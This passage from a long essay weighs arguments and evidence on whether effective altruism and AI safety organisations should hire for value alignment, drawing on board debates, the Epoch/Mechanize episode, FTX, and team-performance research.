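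An opponent replied that the comparison fails because EAs are supposed to change their minds when they meet better arguments. If an EA organisation can keep its direction only by appointing people who already agree, perhaps its arguments are weaker than its members think. Boards also check and challenge an organisation's direction, and the opponent expected a board that was half experienced outsiders to judge risky funding decisions much better than a board of only EAs. The defender answered that directors might be open to every argument and still not run an EA organisation. Most people, for instance, are not very sensitive to scale and will not reliably act on the difference between helping a thousand people and helping a million.

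Another participant proposed a compromise based on how boards vote. A board's values are roughly those of its median member, because a majority decides, but its knowledge of law or accounting depends on the one or two members who know most. A board of nine could therefore choose six members mainly for alignment and three mainly for professional skill. If conflicts of interest forced three of the six to withdraw from a decision, each group would have three votes, and the skill-based members would have a majority only if a fourth withdrew. A critic of the plan thought that large boards tend to be less engaged and preferred three to six deeply committed members. On a very small board, however, a couple of absences can make it impossible to take decisions.

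The two sides also disagreed about how much an outsider can contribute. Someone who had run work tests for would-be grantmakers at EA Funds said that highly skilled professionals consistently missed important considerations, and that some people improved greatly after engaging closely with EA ideas for a year or two. That suggests some of what employers call alignment is knowledge, which a willing newcomer can learn. But the person judging the tests had a view of which considerations were important, so an outsider who rightly rejected that view might also have scored badly.

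In *All of Grayden's Comments + Replies*, Grayden takes a position between the two camps. Grayden founded the EA Good Governance Project, which helps organisations find trustees. In the board debate, Grayden agreed that legal control comes first but said that governance requires skill as well as alignment. Grayden said the community mostly had these skills, but organisations had to be willing to appoint people outside their own clique. Elsewhere, Grayden recommends including people from outside EA, "but with good value alignment", to avoid blind spots.

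### Mission drift

Defenders of hiring for shared values worry about mission drift, the gradual movement of an organisation away from its original goal, because each new employee may help choose the next. If each generation of managers hires successors who care 90% as much about the mission as they do, commitment falls to 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the founders' level after five generations, even though no single appointment makes much difference. If the figure is 98%, commitment is still about 90% of the founders' level.

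The calculation assumes that commitment never recovers. But people often come to care about a mission by working on it, and one experienced recruiter of charity trustees in the 2023 debate had seen many trustees learn about a charity's mission during recruitment. Donors also limit drift, since an EA organisation that moved far from its main funders' goals would soon run out of money. And drift compounds mainly through people who hire or set direction. An accountant who is indifferent to existential risk will not cause drift by doing the accounts, but might if later promoted to chief operating officer.

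Drift from an organisation's original goal isn't always a failure. The founders may have been wrong about what most needed doing, and a team hired for loyalty to that goal would struggle to notice.

### Skills that could speed up AI

AI safety employers have an extra reason to care what their staff believe. Someone who learns how to measure the abilities of advanced AI systems could use that knowledge to build more capable ones, which many people in AI safety think would make a catastrophe more likely. A malaria charity, by contrast, loses little if it trains someone indifferent to its mission who later leaves to work for a supermarket.

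This worry became concrete in 2025, when three former staff of Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, founded Mechanize, which aims to automate work across the whole economy. Epoch had received about $9 million from Open Philanthropy, according to one commenter on the EA Forum. Chris Leong responded there that organisations should be more careful about whom they hire for forecasting and for evaluating AI models. He accepted that such organisations need diverse viewpoints to counter bias, but thought this could work only if the people less worried about AI didn't use what they learned to profit from speeding it up. An employer should therefore consider what people might do after they leave, because they keep the skills and standing they gained from the job. Leong would still consider empowering someone with opposite views who was honest, wise and responsible, and he later agreed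 that "value alignment" was a simplified way to put the point.

Yarrow Bouchard argued that Leong was asking for two incompatible things. A forecasting group could accept that some of its staff would see an AI startup as good for the world, or it could hire only people who expected powerful AI soon and feared it, which would bias its forecasts. David Mathers replied that some people expect AGI to take a long time but still think it very dangerous, and others think the risk is small but too serious to increase. These people could disagree about the forecasts without wanting to speed up AI development. Leong also suggested strict norms, and possibly contracts, against leaving to found AI startups. Bouchard thought the contracts would probably be illegal, and that norms strong enough to work would drive away nonconformists.

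Mathers's reply removes part of the conflict, but Bouchard is right about the rest. This kind of research should inform questions such as how dangerous AI is and whether faster progress would do more harm than good. An employer that required applicants to hold the usual views on these questions would be deciding in advance part of what it was paying people to find out.

A general test of EA values would not have screened out all three founders either. One of them, Matthew Barnett, has said that he still considers himself an effective altruist in the senses that matter. He supports using evidence to improve the world and choosing problems by their scale, and thinks that faster AI would bring large medical and economic benefits to people alive today without causing enough long-term harm to outweigh them. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), the founders answer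 critics who say that their work will destroy the world, and complain that the AI safety community has no single standard argument they could respond to. They disagree with Leong mainly about what AI will do, and only a test of beliefs about AI would have revealed that.

One commenter drew a different lesson from the episode, saying that Epoch had never been especially committed to the usual concerns about AI risk and that funders should have looked more closely at the organisation as a whole. An Epoch co-founder replied that its staff held a range of views, and that he had himself become more sceptical of AI risk as he learned more, which is a change that screening new staff can't prevent.

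Money may influence employees' choices as much as their beliefs do. *Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well* argues that a main function of moral communities is to help people resist selfish incentives by rewarding them for doing the right thing instead of the profitable one. On this view, an employee with ties to such a community is less likely to take a lucrative job that they believe is harmful. The argument doesn't apply to someone who sincerely believes the job is good. Concern about AI is also an imperfect safeguard because, as Mathers noted, projects meant to reduce existential risk have often ended up advancing AI's capabilities.

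### Which jobs need alignment most

Many defenders would therefore vary the requirement by role. They care most about the values of board members and senior leaders, who control the organisation and choose its future staff, and of researchers whose work is hard to judge. In AI safety, they also have reason to include some technical posts, even where a manager can easily check the results, because people could misuse their skills.

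Alignment matters much less for work that outsiders already know how to assess, such as payroll or IT. *Hiring non-EA Talent* points out that a tax authority wants a qualified accountant and doesn't care whether the accountant's confidence intervals are well calibrated. Even so, an employer that hires a specialist with no interest in the mission may later have to choose between blocking that person's promotion and giving them more influence than it intended.

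Defenders disagree about what to do when a committed person applies for one of these easily checked jobs. *Talent, value alignment, and scaling the animal movement* responds to a proposal that animal charities should be cautious about hiring value-aligned people for such work. It favours almost the opposite approach, treating alignment as an advantage when two candidates are equally capable. A commenter suggested a reason for caution, that the aligned candidate might do more good in a job where alignment matters more. The commenter still thought the charity should make the offer and then tell the candidate how they compared with the runner-up, so that the candidate could decide whether the charity really needed them.

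## What the evidence shows

Nobody appears to have compared EA or AI safety organisations that hire for shared values with similar organisations that don't. Critics and defenders of the practice therefore rely on research about other kinds of groups and on what people inside the movement have seen.

### Do like-minded groups judge worse?

ConcernedEAs rely on research into collective intelligence. The best-known paper from that research, by Anita Williams Woolley, Thomas Malone and colleagues, appeared in *Science* in 2010. The researchers put 699 people into groups of two to five and gave each group a mixture of tasks, such as solving visual puzzles, brainstorming and dividing up limited resources. Groups that did well at one task tended to do well at the others. In the first of the paper's two studies, a single factor, which the researchers called *c*, accounted for 43% of the variation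 in groups' scores.

The researchers then measured how strongly various traits correlated with *c*, using a coefficient (*r*) where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Members' average intelligence correlated only weakly with *c* (*r* = 0.15). The correlation was stronger for their average skill at reading emotions from photographs of eyes (*r* = 0.26) and for the proportion of women (*r* = 0.23). In the groups whose conversations the researchers recorded, *c* was lower when a few people did most of the talking (*r* = −0.41). *Collective Intelligence*, a LessWrong post summarising the research, also reports that a group's cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict how well it performed. This is awkward for defenders of hiring for shared values, who expect alignment to bring those benefits.

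This supports ConcernedEAs on how colleagues should treat one another, but it is little help in deciding whom to hire, because people who share an ethical view, such as utilitarianism, can still take turns to speak. The business magazine strategy+business, which interviewed Malone, suggested that teams could improve dramatically if people can learn to read their colleagues better, which is an argument for training.

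In reply to ConcernedEAs, Halstead cited a 2017 paper by Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta that attributes group performance mainly to the intelligence of the individual members. Across three studies with 312 people, individual IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences in performance between groups. Bates and Gupta found no benefit from having more women or more even turn-taking.

Later work does not strongly favour either side. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) combined results from eight samples with 857 groups and found a correlation of 0.26 between *c* and performance on a separate task, which means *c* explained about 7% of the variation in performance. In the few samples that also measured individual IQ, members' average IQ had almost no relationship with performance (*r* = 0.06), which contradicts Bates and Gupta. *High-performing teams* (Rowe, Hattie and Munro) tested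 85 university students and found that two factors described group ability better than one, so researchers still disagree about what *c* is.

Even from a settled answer, an employer would learn little about values. The experimenters didn't compare groups that shared values with groups that didn't. Their volunteers also spent only a few hours on set tasks, whereas an AI safety organisation may spend years on a question whose answer nobody can check.

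ConcernedEAs had claimed that diversity "along essentially all dimensions" is beneficial. Halstead pointed out that people who say this seldom propose recruiting more Trump supporters, religious fundamentalists or people without formal education, although EA has few of any of them. ConcernedEAs conceded that they had overstated the claim. Halstead also gave the example of the Catholic community, which is far more diverse than EA but, in Halstead's view, reasons worse. Catholics come from nearly every country and social class but share a creed, so the example mostly shows that people from different backgrounds can hold the same beliefs.

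In a 1999 study of 92 work groups at a household removals company, Karen Jehn, Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale separately measured differences in age and sex, in education and expertise, and in values. By values they meant members' views of what the group's real task or mission should be. Groups with more varied expertise performed better, partly because they argued more about the work. Where members disagreed about the mission, they were less satisfied, less committed and more likely to want to leave. The researchers concluded that an effective team combines varied information with similar values.

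On that evidence, an AI policy institute should want the civil servant, who shares its mission and knows things its staff don't. The study supports hiring for a shared mission but not for EA orthodoxy, which includes methods and factual beliefs that Jehn and her colleagues would have wanted to vary within a team. However, it covers only one removals company, whose staff find out quickly whether they have done a job properly, and AI policy staff may not. A team that agrees on a mistaken mission may also be happy and still do no good.

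Jesper Sørensen's 2002 study of large companies offers better evidence about changing conditions. Sørensen used an earlier survey in which managers had rated the strength of other firms' cultures in their industry, then examined how much each firm's financial performance varied from year to year. Firms with strong cultures performed more consistently in stable industries, but this advantage disappeared in volatile ones. Sørensen argues that shared beliefs help a firm refine what it already does but make it slower to explore alternatives, much as Van den Steen's model predicts.

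AI safety is surely a volatile field. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what organisations have published about their hiring needs, describes a field with important developments every week. An organisation founded on one picture of how AI will develop may have to abandon it within a year or two. But Sørensen found only that strong-culture firms lost their advantage in volatile industries, not that they did worse than other firms. He also measured how consistent profits were, and a nonprofit can be consistently wrong without any figure showing it.

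### Would outside experts do better?

Critics' most common example of insiders' bad judgement is FTX, Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, which collapsed in November 2022. FTX money had paid for the Future Fund, which made grants to longtermist projects and lasted less than a year. The economist Tyler Cowen wrote that hardly anyone associated with the fund "saw the existential risk to… Future Fund", and that this made him sceptical of their ability to predict existential risk more generally. ConcernedEAs quote him near the start of *Doing EA Better*.

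Halstead thought this was a play on words, because "existential risk" means human extinction or something about as bad in one case, and the failure of an organisation in the other. Researchers had spent an enormous amount of time on the first kind of risk, using standards that nobody applied to FTX.

A commenter in the same thread illustrated the point with an imaginary forecaster who warns of a pandemic called pigeon flu. People would have a strong reason to ignore the warning if the forecaster had been badly wrong about earlier pandemics, a weaker one if the forecaster had made elementary mistakes in a statistics paper, and a still weaker one if the forecaster was bad at video games. The commenter thought that missing the danger to the Future Fund was most like the statistical mistakes, in that it was embarrassing evidence about general competence but not a failed prediction in the relevant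 field.

Another commenter replied that any organisation relying on billions promised by a three-year-old cryptocurrency company should have seen a good chance that the money would never arrive, even without detecting fraud. This part of Cowen's criticism holds up, and Halstead agreed that EAs had handled the governance and risks of working with Bankman-Fried badly.

It is much less clear that different hiring would have helped. Professional investors with no commitment to EA also put money into FTX. One commenter noted that the Future Fund had held an open competition for project ideas, where anyone could have proposed investigating the stability of Bankman-Fried's businesses. As far as the commenter knew, nobody inside or outside the movement did.

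ConcernedEAs describe an entry to an EA criticism contest that warned of the ethical and political risks of taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as Bankman-Fried. The writer used a pseudonym for fear of harming their career, and the entry won nothing. A comment giving detailed reasons to be wary of Bankman-Fried received so many downvotes that its author deleted it. Neither writer seems to have predicted FTX's collapse, but their experience fits Cremer's account of how a group discounts objections. The movement already contained people with doubts, so hiring more of them would have achieved little unless leaders were also more willing to listen.

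Close ties between aligned people created conflicts of interest at Effective Ventures (EV), CEA's parent federation. In *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures*, Robinson (2024) explains that one board member, Nick Beckstead, was chief executive of the FTX Foundation and another, William MacAskill, advised it. EV had a policy on conflicts of interest, but the board didn't discuss it regularly, and its culture gave members little incentive to urge one another to withdraw from decisions. The charity regulator for England and Wales later found no evidence of unmanaged conflicts over the foundation's money. Robinson, who became chief executive of EV's American arm after FTX collapsed, still sees a trade-off, because the board members who know EA best are also the most likely to have conflicts.

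Robinson already valued professional experience more than many people in EA did before taking the job, and the job strengthened that view, especially for law and finance. EV had not built a legal team before the crisis, so it paid outside lawyers higher rates to work on reforms at short notice. Those lawyers varied greatly in quality, and Robinson regrets not vetting them more carefully. Outside lawyers often push for whatever minimises legal risk, even when an organisation would accept some risk for its mission. Robinson therefore recommends having an in-house lawyer who is aligned enough to weigh the advice of outside lawyers who are more expert but less aligned.

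The closest thing to a direct test comes from a comment on *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures*. The commenter had wanted EV to hire more outside experts, and made a spreadsheet of every major problem they knew EV had faced, recording whether experts from outside EA had helped. They expected it to support their case, but found to their dismay that EAs had outperformed the experts about as often as the reverse. A second person did a similar exercise and also found stark examples on both sides.

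The result deserves some weight because it went against what the commenter wanted to show. But the two exercises may well have covered many of the same events, and each relied on one insider's judgement of who had done better. Another reader asked to see the spreadsheet or a few examples from it, but it appears to be unpublished, so nobody else can check how many problems it lists or what counted as helping.

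The same reader suspected that EV had usually called in the experts after something had already gone wrong. A talented expert who joins mid-crisis will probably do badly if the organisation was built around different skills, but might have done very well if it had planned around them from the start. For example, an accountant hired after the main donor went bankrupt might have prevented the crisis by insisting on reserves two years earlier, but the spreadsheet would record only how they coped with it.

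The tally is therefore better evidence about hiring consultants in an emergency than about recruiting experienced staff in normal times. It counts against the view that outsiders generally do better, but it is compatible with Robinson's advice, because an organisation with very few experts could gain from hiring more even if experts and EAs did equally well on average.

### What do screening questions detect?

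Employers who say they want mission alignment may be testing for familiarity with the community instead. In 2026, two people who were trying to move into AI safety from other careers published on the EA Forum an analysis of 25 interviews. They interviewed 18 experienced professionals who had entered the field or were trying to, and seven organisation leaders and talent practitioners. Five interviewees on the hiring side independently described questions about values that depended on this familiarity, covering which events applicants had attended, which programmes they had taken part in and how fluently they used the vocabulary.

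Someone who talked to a recruiter every month but never thought seriously about AI risk could do better on such questions than a civil servant who has worried about it for years. One person who matched candidates with employers described being asked to screen for "taste", judgement and a unique online presence, none of which had an agreed definition. Nine candidates didn't know which signals mattered, and one had tried describing the same career differently depending on whether an organisation seemed to care more about alignment or competence.

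The 18 professionals are not a representative sample. Most came forward after the authors' first article, which argued that the route into AI safety was unreliable and invited readers to share their experiences, so people with complaints had more reason to respond. The results also don't separate those who had found jobs from those still looking. Self-selection matters less for the five accounts from the hiring side, since employers have little reason to invent faults in their own methods. But seven interviewees are too few to show how common the practice is, and the article doesn't reproduce the questions.

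An employer could use community membership as a test of commitment for years without noticing how many committed applicants it rejected. Suppose 100 people apply for jobs, 20 from the community and 80 from outside, and 80% of the insiders and 40% of the outsiders really care about the mission. An employer that accepts only insiders ends up with 20 people, 16 of whom care. The test seems to work well because four in five of the people the employer gets to know are committed. But the employer never meets the 32 outsiders who also care, and they make up two-thirds of the 48 committed applicants.

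Some employers do look beyond membership of the EA community. In a 2025 discussion on the Forum, someone who had done a lot of hiring in AI safety said that they checked only whether a candidate would treat the team's mission as a priority. They found it hard to imagine how someone with that priority could fail to show it. They had hired at least four people without the usual signs of EA alignment, but admitted that they could plausibly have passed over two or three of them if whoever read the CVs hadn't recognised their unfamiliar achievements.

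Employers can also misjudge outsiders' experience. In a comment on the 2026 article, a public health worker with more than 20 years' experience, mostly in government, said several people had called former government employees too "rigid and rule-bound" for AI safety. The commenter's own colleagues, however, constantly had to design responses to new problems with too little information, which is close to what AI safety employers say they need.

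Other research from the same period offers explanations for unfilled posts that don't involve values. In late 2025, MATS Research, which runs a training programme for AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. The interviewees described many promising junior researchers and too few senior ones to supervise them. A senior researcher can mentor only a few people well, so organisations look for recruits who need almost no supervision, and they dread making a bad hire. They most trust their own experience of working with a candidate, or a strong reference from a colleague whose standards they know.

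If employers rely on references from people they trust, an outsider could pass any fair test of values and still lose to someone whose former supervisor the employer trusts. This would look like favouritism towards the community, although the employer was only trying to avoid a hiring mistake. MATS Research has an interest in this explanation because its programme gives candidates such references, and it recommends that mentors write standardised evaluations.

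A shortage of mentors better explains the rejection of new graduates than of people with 15 years' experience, who should need less supervision. The MATS interviews also dealt mainly with technical research. Interviewees in governance wanted direct experience of government, which many technically strong applicants lack. Our civil servant has plenty of it, so a rejection would need another explanation.

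*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that organisations want people who are both experienced and committed for senior operations jobs, but the market mostly provides "well-aligned juniors or unaligned seniors". A grantmaker who had entered the profession young told the author that grantmaking faced the same choice, and that an inexperienced but aligned person was usually the better bet because experienced outsiders didn't always work out. The author had been in AI safety for only four months and warns that the review relies heavily on a few prolific sources, including MATS.

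Employers who judge value alignment by a candidate's vocabulary and the events they have attended would report a shortage of aligned senior candidates even if none existed, because few people with long careers elsewhere have needed to learn the vocabulary. The shortage may still be real, but nobody can tell its size from employers' impressions alone.

Claims that no outsiders have the right skills are similarly uncertain. The review found almost no pool of people outside AI safety with experience of fieldbuilding (attracting people to a field and helping its organisations work together). When a reader questioned this, the author replied that such people exist but are hard to find, because they have no shared professional network and rarely use "fieldbuilding" in their job titles. Another commenter still found the claim astounding, arguing that environmental, labour and religious movements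 have done such work for decades, employ tens of thousands of organisers and have networks of their own, many of them on LinkedIn.

How long outsiders take to learn about AI safety matters too. The 2026 article followed an earlier round of research by the same team, consisting of seven interviews and one written response. Several participants in that research said that a competent senior professional could learn enough for most non-research roles in weeks. One organisation had hired someone with no AI safety experience who learned that quickly and greatly improved its efficiency. Leong, who had urged caution after the Mechanize episode, doubted that this was possible without a great deal of individual mentoring. If the participants are right, employers who reject applicants for lacking context are turning away people they could train within a month or two, but if Leong is right, training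 outsiders would take up mentoring time that is already scarce in the field.

Most of the organisations in that first round relied on work tests for operations jobs, whatever they thought about alignment. Such tests can also keep employers from trusting outside credentials too much. In the later interviews, one organisation reported that candidates with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled. But a work test is useful only if it resembles the job, and one candidate described a test of different skills from those in the job description.
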